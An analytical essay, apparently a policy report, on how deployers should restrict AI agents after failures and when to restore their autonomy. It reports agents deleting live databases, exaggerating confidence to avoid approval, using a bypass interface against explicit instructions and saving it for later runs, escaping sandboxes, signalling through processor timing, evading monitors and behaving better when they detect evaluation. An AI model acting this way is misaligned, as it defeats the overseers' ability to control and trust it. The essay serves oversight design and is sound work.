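Narrower permissions do limit the damage, as the objection says, but they may leave the agent just as likely to attempt something harmful. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can respect every permission boundary and still exceed their task. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

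Tighter permissions weaken the case for reducing an agent's autonomy because they limit the harm a failure can cause. If the agent can reach only a disposable test system, a failed attempt may matter less than the time someone would spend approving its work.

A deployer in Crane's position had good reason to restrict the agent, at least where it could destroy live data. Other businesses depended on that database, the cause was uncertain, and an approval step would have been a small burden. The same reasons do little to justify stopping routine work in a staging environment that couldn't reach live systems.

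### Letting the agent decide when to ask

To avoid constant prompts, a deployer might let the agent act alone whenever it is confident enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that this arrangement forces a choice between three things:

- **helpfulness**, meaning that the agent always chooses the most valuable action;
- **calibration**, meaning that its stated confidence always equals its real chance of success;
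- **autonomy**, meaning that it never has to wait for approval.

The proof concerns an agent that knows its chance of success and an overseer who does not. The overseer decides in advance how approval will depend on the agent's stated confidence. A scoring rule for accuracy gives the agent its best expected score only if it reports its confidence honestly. On some tasks, even the most valuable action has a chance of success below the overseer's threshold.

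The impossibility follows because, on such a task, an agent that chooses the most valuable action and reports its confidence honestly falls below the threshold, so it can't act alone. To get approval, it has to exaggerate its confidence or choose a safer, less valuable action.

A more useful result concerns what happens if training also rewards the agent for acting alone. Let *p* be its real chance of success and *r* the confidence it reports. Under the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, misreporting costs (*r* − *p*)². With a threshold of *t*, exaggerating pays if

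*w*ₐ × *R* > *w*꜀ × (*t* − *p*)²

where *R* is the value of the task, and *w*ₐ and *w*꜀ are the weights that training gives to autonomy and calibration. Suppose the threshold is 90%, the real chance is 70%, and *R* and *w*꜀ are both 1. Exaggerating costs only 0.04, so it pays whenever the weight on autonomy is above 0.04.

The overseer can allow for this by raising the approval threshold if she knows the exact weight. If the weight is 0.04 and she wants to approve tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, she can set the threshold at 90%. Agents with a real chance of 70% or more will report enough confidence to pass, and the rest would lose more by exaggerating that much than they would gain from approval. But a deployer rarely knows what a developer's training rewarded. Checking the reports against results is also slow, because the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the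 square of the exaggeration. Detecting an exaggeration of 1 percentage point takes about 100 times as many tasks as detecting one of 10 points.

Lovén and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions and kept the answer with the best combined score for calibration and autonomy. When autonomy had four times the weight of calibration, the calibration error was 41% higher than when autonomy had no weight. The experiment selected among finished answers and did not train the model, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how strongly the mechanism affects current agents.

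They suggest two solutions. A separate critic that isn't rewarded for autonomy can report the confidence in the agent's place. Or the agent can hand tasks below the threshold to a competent person or system, if something outside the agent enforces the handover. In both cases, the agent gives up autonomy on the difficult tasks. A deployer whose agent has just failed with misplaced confidence should therefore not use the agent's own confidence to decide when it needs supervision.

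### Restriction as a punishment

The remaining reason to reduce an agent's autonomy is to sanction it for what it did. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people look for someone to punish after serious harm. As machines cause more of that harm, the machine will often be unable to deserve punishment, and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher calls this a *retribution gap* and worries that people will punish scapegoats instead. A company could make an agent a scapegoat by publicly retiring it while leaving the same token in the same file.

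Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch take the idea of punishing machines more seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They consider cases in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no individual is to blame. They accept that punishing the system could express condemnation on behalf of the victims and deter developers and owners who would lose a valuable product. They also note that the law already punishes companies. But they conclude that extending civil liability and modestly changing criminal law would achieve most of these benefits with fewer drawbacks.

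A penalty is unlikely to deter the agent itself. Deterrence works on someone who knows about a penalty, wants to avoid it, and can change her behaviour to do so. The run that deleted the database has ended, so a penalty now can't influence it. A developer may retrain the model, but that is closer to repair than to punishment, because retraining changes the model's tendencies directly and doesn't depend on fear.

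A deployer could still warn later runs that agents lose their access if they delete databases. Like any instruction, the warning might reduce deletions, and an investigator could measure the effect with a replay. But if a model did want to keep its access, the warning would also give it a reason to hide its mistakes. A deployer who already has good evidence that the agent is dangerous gains little by calling the restriction a punishment.

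### Whether a restriction could wrong the agent

An AI agent might have interests of its own, whether or not it can deserve blame. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future, and that either property might make their interests matter morally. They ask companies to start assessing their systems and preparing policies, though they do not claim that any current system has such interests. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that an AI with the same morally relevant psychological and social properties as a human would deserve similar consideration, because being artificial makes no moral difference by itself.

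In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue on more practical grounds that advanced AI systems with their own goals should be allowed to make contracts and own property, because a system that benefits from cooperating with people has less reason to fight them. A system that owns property would also have something to lose, so a fine might deter it, while nothing clearly deters current agents.

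If an agent did have interests, quarantine would be a better model for restricting it than prison. A traveller with a dangerous infection has done nothing wrong, but a health authority may isolate her to protect others. The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses this comparison to argue that a state could detain dangerous criminals even if nobody deserved to suffer for a crime. Because the authority isolates the traveller only to protect others, it should restrict her no more than necessary, release her when the danger has passed, and treat her well in the meantime.

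These limits would suit agents too. A deployer could require approvals or withdraw credentials while the agent remained dangerous, but could not justify making it suffer. She could protect a live database even if she were unsure whether the agent has interests, just as a health authority can act before an outbreak even if it is unsure about an infection.

Comparing restrictions to quarantine probably overstates what most of them would take from an agent. Quarantine separates a person from her family and work, whereas withdrawing an access token removes access granted by someone else for a particular job. An employer can take back an employee's key to the server room without wronging him. It is also unclear who would lose anything, because the run that caused the harm is over and a new run that starts with fewer permissions never had the old ones.

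Permanently deleting a model could be more serious, because it would rule out correcting a mistake about the model's interests. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A developer can also preserve a model that has caused harm while keeping it out of use. Investigators may need to run the model again, as METR found when OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

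## Choosing what to restrict

A deployer who decides to impose restrictions after a failure has to choose which agents to restrict and what to stop them from doing. Both choices depend mainly on what caused the failure. A restriction that ignores the cause may stop useful work without making another failure less likely.

### Which agents to cover

The narrowest restriction covers one copy of the agent. This is rarely useful, because the next copy starts with the same model, instructions and credentials. It makes sense only if something is unique to that copy, such as a memory file containing a mistaken belief or an attacker's instructions.

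A wider restriction can cover one deployment, every agent on the same model version, or a whole class, such as all agents that can delete live data. It should usually cover every agent that shares the cause. How many agents that includes depends on which part is at fault, because some parts are more widely used than others. A gap in PocketOS's project rules affects only PocketOS's agents. A missing safeguard in Cursor affects all of Cursor's customers, whichever model they choose. If Claude Opus 4.6 tends to respond to failed logins by deleting things, other companies' products that run on it may do the same. The overly powerful token was a danger with any agent or script that could read the file.

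A deployer controls only her own agents, so she may have to ask a developer or tool provider to make the wider change. Until they do, she can restrict all her agents that depend on the faulty part.

### When a failure record loses its subject

Developers often replace their models. If a deployer records a failure under the old model's name, the replacement starts with a clean record, even though it may have had similar training and will probably use the same instructions and access tokens. An agent that fails in 1% of its tasks has a 37% chance of completing the first 100 without a failure, so a good start under a new name is weak evidence that the replacement is more reliable. A developer can also change a model without renaming it, so the old record may no longer describe the model in use.

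It is safer to record the failure by its cause as well as the model's name, and to keep the recorded situation as a test for the next model. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars in the state, takes a related precaution. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for new rules explains that applicants for testing permits must list their driving software's version so that the department can track risks by version. The manufacturer holds the permits, so renaming a car would not separate it from its history.

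### Kinds of restriction

- **Fewer permissions** limit the damage whatever the agent tries to do, but leave it just as likely to try.
- **Human approval** for certain actions works only if the reviewer understands them and has time to refuse.
- **Narrower tasks** keep the agent away from situations in which it fails. An instruction to stay within the task may not be enough, so the permissions should shrink too.
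- **Spending, time or volume limits** reduce the damage from repeated errors. If Claude Code had been able to delete only 100 files an hour, its user would have kept about 47,900 of the 48,000.
- **Closer monitoring** helps against slow harm, because somebody notices it sooner.
- **Withdrawal** stops the agent completely, and somebody else has to do its work.

Several large and mid-sized American banks have combined most of these. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report from 23 November, describes their response to the attack on Hugging Face. The banks are giving their internal agents fewer credentials, separating them from critical systems, and limiting how long they run and how much work they do. They also keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so an agent can't alter the evidence of what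 it did. Because withdrawing an agent can disrupt a bank, the banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

The report relies on unnamed sources, and some details come from only one. No bank had suffered such an incident. The banks restricted a whole class of agents because of another company's failure. That seems a reasonable basis for restricting access to credentials and records, because any agent could misuse them and most agents can work without them. It would be a weaker reason for withdrawing agents. OpenAI said that the models behind the attack had fewer safeguards than its public products, so their behaviour is limited evidence about an ordinary loan-processing agent.

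### Matching the restriction to the cause

The table suggests a restriction for each of several causes that an investigator might find. The last column applies it to PocketOS.

| Diagnosed cause | Fitting restriction | Who or what it should cover | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential allows more than the task requires | Replace it with a narrower one, or store it elsewhere | Every agent and script that can reach it | A token that cannot delete volumes |
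| A tool carries out irreversible actions at once | Add a delay, or an approval that the agent cannot give itself | Every user of the tool | Railway's 48-hour delay |
| The instructions have a gap | Correct them, and require approval for the actions they missed until a replay shows the effect | Every agent with those instructions | A rule against deleting storage as well as git data |
| The surrounding software lets dangerous commands through | Block them outside the model | Every deployment of that product | A stop in Cursor before destructive commands |
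| The model makes bad decisions in a recognisable situation | Hand that situation to a person | Every agent on that model version | Failed logins go to an engineer |
| An attacker can plant instructions in what the agent reads | Keep powerful tools away from agents that read outside material | Every agent that reads such material | No sign of this |
| The agent repeats small errors very quickly | Limit the number of actions per hour | Every agent doing similar work | Little use against one command |
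| Nobody knows the cause | Restrict irreversible actions for a short, fixed period | Every agent that might share the fault | Approval for changes to live data during the investigation |

At PocketOS, changing the token and the rules on deletion would probably have achieved more than requiring a person to approve everything the agent did. In the invented replay of a similar case, approvers who refused 13.6% of the deletions, the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would have reduced the losses from 40 runs in 100 to about 35. The narrower token and clearer instruction together reduced them to none.

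Demoting the agent would also have left the token in its file, where the next agent could find it. If the company required approval only for deleting live data, reviewers would seldom see a request, so they might take each one more seriously.

If Railway did not offer a token limited to changing domains, PocketOS could have kept the broad token in a small separate program that accepted only requests to change domains.

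### Limits on driverless cars

Vehicle regulators have made similar choices. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom a hit-and-run driver had knocked into its path. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but left in place its permit for testing with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The restriction covered the whole fleet, but it reduced the cars' autonomy rather than banning them, because they could still drive with a person ready to take over.

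The department gave several grounds, including that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported the department's complaint that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. Cruise said it had shared the video promptly. The DMV's statement does not rank the grounds, so it is unclear whether the collision alone would have led to the same decision. But withholding evidence makes a broad restriction easier to justify, because a regulator that doesn't know what went wrong cannot tell whether a narrower one, such as keeping the cars off busy streets, would be enough. The same applies when an AI developer refuses to hand over its logs.

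California has since given the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a wider choice of restrictions. The DMV announced the final rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under these rules, it can order a company to run fewer cars in an area, avoid certain roads or weather, operate for fewer hours, or put a test driver or support worker in each car. It normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting a permit, but can act at once against an imminent hazard.

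The rules also match the scope of one kind of suspension to its cause. An immediate suspension based on a federal recall concerning the driving system applies only to the recalled vehicles. A company that misrepresents safety information can still lose its whole permit immediately. The rules also require the manufacturer to tell the owners of affected cars about a restriction and the reason for it. Anyone restricting an AI agent could do the same for its users, since people who rely on an agent need to know what it has stopped doing.

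Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the Secretary of State similar powers. The minister can attach conditions to a vehicle's authorisation, change them temporarily or permanently, or suspend the authorisation for a fixed or indefinite period. A guide to the Act by the law firm CMS gives the example of a vehicle that can drive itself safely only on motorways in daylight. The minister must normally give the company notice and reasons, then consider its reply. The company can appeal on grounds such as a mistaken finding of fact or an unreasonable decision. The government's website still labels Part 1 of the Act, which contains these powers, as including provisions not yet in force.

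Under one provision, any changed authorisation must be one that the minister could have granted from scratch. A similar test would be particularly useful for agents. After restricting an agent, a deployer can ask whether she would approve it in its new form if nobody had used it before. An agent whose commands must be approved by someone who cannot read them would fail this test, even though it is more restricted than before.

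Restricting an agent may also shift liability. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) uses the British law as a model for AI agents and proposes five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more as users lost control. A deployer who moved an agent to a lower level could therefore become more liable for its mistakes, which would be fair only if the move gave her real control.

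### Tying authority to current evidence

A fixed restriction can become too loose or too strict when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority whenever the evidence supporting that authority changes.

1. The person or company in charge sets a maximum for what the agent may do.
2. A control system outside the agent collects the evidence that is both *valid*, meaning still sound in itself, and *applicable* to the present conditions.
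3. It works out which claims about the agent this evidence supports.
4. A policy turns those claims into permissions, limits and approval requirements, which can never exceed the maximum.

Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets, and prices then begin to swing violently. The test results are still valid for calm markets, but they don't show how the agent will behave in this one. The system might therefore reduce the size of the agent's orders or require approval for them, even though the agent hasn't changed. The test results will apply again when the market calms down.

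The system also has to handle actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Each change in the agent's authority increases a version number. If the agent gets permission for an order under version 41, and the system reduces the agent's trading limit while the order is still in the queue, the current version becomes 42. The order is then rejected at the last checkpoint before the broker because its version is out of date, and the agent has to request permission again.

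Shajari tested a prototype in scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. These tests show that the mechanism can work in one artificial setting, but not that it prevents harm in general. The mechanism also depends on someone deciding beforehand which changes matter. At PocketOS, a failed login could have suspended the agent's authority to delete, but only if someone had listed failed logins as a relevant change and the system had detected the failure.

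*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for individual actions, called a *runtime assurance contract*. A consequential action must pass every mandatory check, or "gate", before it can go ahead. An unknown result counts as a failure, and good results on other gates can't make up for a failure. If a gate requires confirmation that no live system uses a volume, an agent can't delete the volume without checking, which the PocketOS agent said it had not done.

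The alternative is to add up warning signs and refuse an action if the total is too high:

refuse if *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + *w*₃*m*₃ ≥ *τ*

Here each *m* measures a warning sign, each *w* is that sign's weight, and *τ* is the threshold. Zabolotnii found an example with a threshold of 0.6 in a software vendor's documentation. A message with an 85% probability of asking for someone's credentials scores 0.38 on that sign alone, so it gets through.

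To compare the two rules, Zabolotnii created 174 file changes that a coding agent might propose, half of them harmful. Of the harmful changes, 63 should be refused and 24 needed human review. With the vendor's example settings, the score let through 56 of the changes that should be refused and all 24 that needed review. The gates let through 7 changes, all of which needed review. After Zabolotnii improved the gates' detectors, the gates stopped every harmful change and wrongly refused 2 of the 87 harmless ones.

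A better-tuned score made the same decisions as the gates. Zabolotnii proves that this happens when each warning sign is either present or absent and the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. One warning is then enough for a refusal, as it is with gates. A deployer can use either method, as long as good results on other signs cannot offset a serious warning.

Neither rule can protect against a danger that no detector catches. When another company's model wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates, the gates let through 35 of 79 harmful changes. Some of these were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, but Zabolotnii still counts 16 misses among the 62 that were relevant. In a later test with 72 simulated actions, the contract did no better than a conventional system that kept the same records and followed the same policy. The evidence therefore supports requiring every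 mandatory check to pass, but it does not show that a new kind of system is needed to apply that rule.

### How restrictions go wrong

A restriction is too broad if it stops much more than the cause requires. A company could respond to a case like PocketOS by banning every agent on the same model. Its employees would then do the work themselves and make their own mistakes, or switch to an agent on another model that could still reach the same token. Refusing every uncertain action can also do harm, and Zabolotnii mentions delayed medical care and denied services. A hospital would therefore need a person ready to take over whenever its agent stopped.

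A restriction that is too narrow leaves another route to the harm open. A deployer might forbid the command "volumeDelete" but allow the agent to overwrite everything in the volume. In Zabolotnii's tests, a simple permission check covered only the file path the agent declared. It let through all 12 changes in which a permitted path was a link to a forbidden location.

The agent may also move its work to a tool that nobody is watching. Zabolotnii describes an incident in which an agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent could save skills for later runs, so it kept the bypass and went on improving it, and each new run could start with a way around the restriction. Business Standard reports that the American banks are preparing for a similar problem by studying how to detect an agent that has started using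 an employee's credentials.

The check should therefore be as close as possible to what the deployer wants to protect. Shajari points out that an early check, such as one made when the agent picks a tool, cannot guarantee that a delayed action will still be acceptable when it takes effect. Shajari also notes that every route to the protected system has to pass through the check. For a database, this means the service that carries out deletions should check each request, whether it comes from an agent, a script or a person. The deployer can test the restriction by replaying the original failure with it in place.

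## Giving autonomy back

A deployer who has restricted an agent learns little by waiting. If the agent stopped deleting volumes because it lost its access token, a month without deletions does not show that it has stopped trying. Before she lifts the restriction, she should be able to establish four things.

1. **Investigators know the cause.** With a trained model, this rarely means finding a faulty part. It is enough to know which conditions raise the failure rate in a replay and which lower it.
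2. **The repair addresses that cause.** The same replay, run again with the repair in place, should produce far fewer failures.
3. **The repair broke nothing else.** An agent that has learned never to delete storage may also refuse legitimate clean-ups, or stop for help so often that people begin approving its requests unread.
4. **Somebody else has checked.** The party that wants the agent back has a reason to see the evidence favourably. The checker needs the logs, enough time, and the authority to say no.

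In the invented replay of a case like PocketOS, a narrower token prevented every loss, but the agent still attempted deletion in 41 of 100 runs. That fix would justify letting the agent work unattended wherever it can reach only the narrow token, but not giving it a token that can delete live data.

A deployer can set out her reasons for restoring an agent's autonomy in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about a system in a given context, so she should lift restrictions one at a time, with evidence for each. If investigators never find the cause of the malfunction, she can still let the agent take actions that people can easily undo, but for irreversible ones she has to rely on testing and on safeguards outside the agent.

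### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent fails in exactly 1% of trials. It gets through one trial with probability 0.99, and through *n* independent trials with probability 0.99ⁿ. The deployer wants an agent this bad to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, she therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. An agent with a failure rate above 1% would be even less likely to pass. The table adds two tests and shows the chance that a good agent passes each one.

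| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 1% | 0 | 299 | 74% |
| Rate below 1% | 1 | 473 | 92% |
| Rate below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 74% |

Allowing one failure takes 174 more trials but makes the deployer much less likely to reject a good agent because of one unlucky run. She has to choose the test beforehand. If she plans for 299 trials and extends them to 473 only after seeing a failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Repeated attempts raise that chance further. If a developer makes ten useless repairs to the same agent and runs 299 fresh trials after each, the chance of at least one set without failures is about 40%. The checker should therefore ask to see every set of trials, including the abandoned ones.

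"95% confidence" describes how often the test would catch a bad agent, not the probability that this agent is good. The two are almost equal under a uniform prior, but a deployer who has just lost a database may have grounds for a more pessimistic prior. In that case, 299 clean trials would leave her less than 95% sure that the agent is good.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the dangerous situation arises. If an agent encounters 20 failed logins a year while it has access to live data, the chance of at least one loss each year is 18% at a 1% failure rate and about 2% at a 0.1% rate.

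### When tests do not resemble the work

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the work the agent will do. Suppose one ordinary task in 500 involves a failed login with a powerful token nearby, and that the agent deletes a database every time. There is a 55% chance that this situation never comes up in 299 ordinary tasks, so the agent would probably pass. The deployer needs 299 trials of the dangerous situation itself. She should also vary the file names, the error messages and the wording of the request, because 299 runs of one script mainly measure how the agent handles that script.

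Even a realistic set of trials can mislead if the agent recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. Those models are now old, but the problem remains. In the change log for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, revised on 9 September 2026, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures in its flagship model "does not establish reliability across settings", and that people should read the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. The card also describes "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar when they planned around a check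 that did not exist.

A test can be much less informative when the agent recognises that it is being tested. If an agent recognises 80% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 60 of 299 clean trials carry any information about how it behaves in real use, and 60 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 5%. The deployer cannot rely on counting the trials in which the agent mentions a test to find out how many it recognised, because reasoning traces often leave out what influenced the model.

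One way around this is to let the agent work on real tasks while a separate system holds each consequential action for a person to inspect. The agent has fewer clues that it is being tested, and that person can stop a bad command before it does damage. But dangerous situations are rare in real work, so the deployer will usually need staged trials too.

### Promotion by correction rate

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule for increasing an agent's autonomy in steps. The rule applies to each skill separately, so an agent might send invoices alone while a person still approves its refunds. The agent begins by observing people. In the next tier, it drafts in a sandbox and a supervisor reviews every draft. Then it prepares outputs that take effect once a person approves them. In the top tier, it acts alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

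The main evidence is the *correction rate* in a window of consecutive outputs:

*ρ* = outputs that a person had to correct / outputs in the window

After a period of observation, a person's authorisation is enough to move the agent into the sandbox. For every later promotion, including the one out of the sandbox, the agent moves up only if all of these hold:

- *ρ* is lower than it was three windows earlier;
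- *ρ* is no higher than a fixed limit;
- enough outputs reach an acceptable quality score, if the deployer has a validated way of scoring them;
- a person explicitly authorises the promotion.

Suppose each window contains 50 outputs and the limit is 5%. A reviewer corrects 9 outputs in the first window, 6 in the second, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth. The correction rate has fallen from 18% to 4%, so the agent meets the first two conditions. If the deployer requires 90% of outputs to reach the quality threshold and 46 of the 50 (92%) do, the agent also meets the third, but its autonomy does not increase until somebody signs off.

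The agent drops a tier automatically if its correction rate rises above a second limit or its inputs become too unlike those it has seen. To regain the higher tier, it has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

Because the formula requires the correction rate to fall, an agent with no corrections in any window can never be promoted. A deployer could fix this by requiring only that the rate has not risen. A single window is also a small sample. With 2 corrections in 50, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

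A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, an agent that got a quarter of its outputs wrong would show a correction rate of 3.4% and pass. Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors from time to time to guard against this. The problem probably gets worse in the top tier, where people review less.

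The pilot gave a model 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a second model scored the answers on six qualities. Turning an expert's material into structured guidance raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The average fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic, and a different way of combining candidate answers restored it. The scores come from one body of material and have no confidence intervals. The pilot did not test the promotion rule or measure whether agents that reach the top tier cause less harm.

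For a deployer recovering from a serious failure, the larger weakness is that the correction rate counts a deleted database and a clumsy sentence as one correction each. The rule suits routine quality, but the rare action that caused the failure should be tested in a separate set of trials.

### Losing authority quickly and regaining it slowly

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a policy that adjusts an agent's authority while it works. At each interval, the policy combines three scores between 0 and 1 into a measure of readiness:

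readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Readiness corresponds to one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The agent loses authority at once if readiness falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval. It gains one level only after readiness has been at least 0.05 above the boundary for three intervals in a row. Otherwise its level stays the same, even if readiness corresponds to a different one.

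For example, an agent with trust of 0.8, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 has a readiness of 0.60, which puts it at level 3. If something goes wrong and those scores change to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, readiness drops to 0.29 and the agent falls to level 1 in one interval. It then needs three intervals at 0.40 or above to reach level 2 and three more at 0.55 or above to reach level 3, so regaining both levels takes at least six intervals.

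The gap between the two thresholds keeps the agent from switching back and forth between levels. With a single boundary at 0.50, an agent whose readiness wavered between 0.49 and 0.51 would change level at every interval. It might start moving customer records with permission to finish and lose that permission halfway. Under the policy, changes that small neither raise the agent from level 2 nor drop it from level 3. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it so that a heater does not switch on and off every few seconds.

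The drawback is that an agent's level depends on its history as well as its current readiness. If readiness settles at 0.53, an agent that has fallen to level 2 stays there, while an identical agent that never fell stays at level 3.

Shihab and colleagues ran the policy on 100 simulated sequences of scores, each with a sudden decline and a later recovery. They compared it with a symmetric policy, which requires three intervals of evidence in both directions.

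| Result | Unequal thresholds | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first restriction | 0 intervals | 2 intervals |
| Delay before the first promotion, once recovery begins | 10.7 intervals | 17.1 intervals |
| Share of those promotions while trust was below 0.60 | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| Too much authority during a sudden decline | 0.8 of 20 intervals | 9.8 of 20 intervals |
| Too much authority when the decline took 20 intervals | 15.9 of 20 intervals | 9.9 of 20 intervals |

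The last row shows a serious flaw. If readiness falls by 0.30 over 20 intervals, it drops by about 0.015 each time, which is too little to trigger the rule for sudden falls. The agent therefore keeps its authority however unready it becomes. Shihab and colleagues suggest a second trigger based on how low readiness is, but they have not tested it.

Another weakness of the readiness formula is that high trust and stability scores can offset high risk. An agent that scores 0.9 on both has a readiness of 0.52 even at maximum risk, which qualifies it for level 3. The simulation also involved no real agent. The scores were random numbers, and the levels had no permissions attached.

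Neither of these rules depends on why an agent failed. A deployer can use them to manage an agent's authority from day to day, but an agent that deletes a database only after a failed login could score well on both until a login fails again.

### How OpenAI restarted its models

OpenAI stopped and restarted its most advanced models several times in 2026. The first restart came days before the attack on Hugging Face. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, closed the agents' route to administrator access and rebuilt the shared repository. It then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, although the agents could still communicate using ordinary permissions. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

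OpenAI was more careful after the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Staff reviewed research jobs one at a time before letting them resume. The company also required stronger isolation and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every job that used tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI sensibly kept the largest training run on hold while smaller, lower-stakes runs produced evidence about the models' behaviour.

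These measures did not cover every place where the models ran. On 25 July, five days after OpenAI moved to contain its own agents, Britain's AI Security Institute began a cyber evaluation with live internet access. The instructions named several systems as out of bounds. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, and the rest another developer's model.

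OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained a new internal model since that date. The post calculates that about 10,000 copies were working together on a mathematical problem by 1 September, and argues that nobody could have known so soon whether the model was aligned. Four days is very little time to build a track record, although a mathematical problem should require few permissions.

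On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and tool use for its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. It announced the resumption on 23 October, and several outlets reported the terms.

- **No live internet.** Models train in an offline environment with stored copies of web pages, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains.
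- **Attacks on its own defences.** OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape. After July it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In one experiment, isolated agents passed messages through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.
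- **Repairs.** The company patched software, tightened network limits and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the tests exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool.

OpenAI said that in the tests it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and it depends on the monitors working.

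The table judges the three restarts by the four conditions.

| Restart | Cause known? | Repair addressed it? | Nothing else broken? | Checked by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, early July | Only in part | No; the agents were soon communicating again | No; the rebuild erased the agents' messages, which were evidence | No sign of it |
| Largest training run, 28 August | The route, mostly; the motives less so | In part; another agent got out on 20 September | No public evidence | METR had studied the attack, but not the new safeguards |
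| Training, 1 October | The route, yes | Yes for the known routes, and the internet ban limits unknown ones | Unclear | Not before the restart, on the public evidence |

The October restart is the best of the three, because cutting off the internet protects outsiders even if OpenAI has misunderstood why its agents try to escape. But good behavior on stored web pages doesn't show how a model will behave on the live web, so reconnecting it should be a separate decision with its own trials. According to Business Standard, the condition for reconnection is OpenAI's own view that its safeguards are adequate, which leaves the decision with the party that wants the access.

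OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had planned to release it in October. OpenAI applied the second condition strictly, withholding the model because the tests still showed the fault.

### Who checks the developers

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. If the lower figure is right, monitors would have missed any escape in about a quarter of the traffic.

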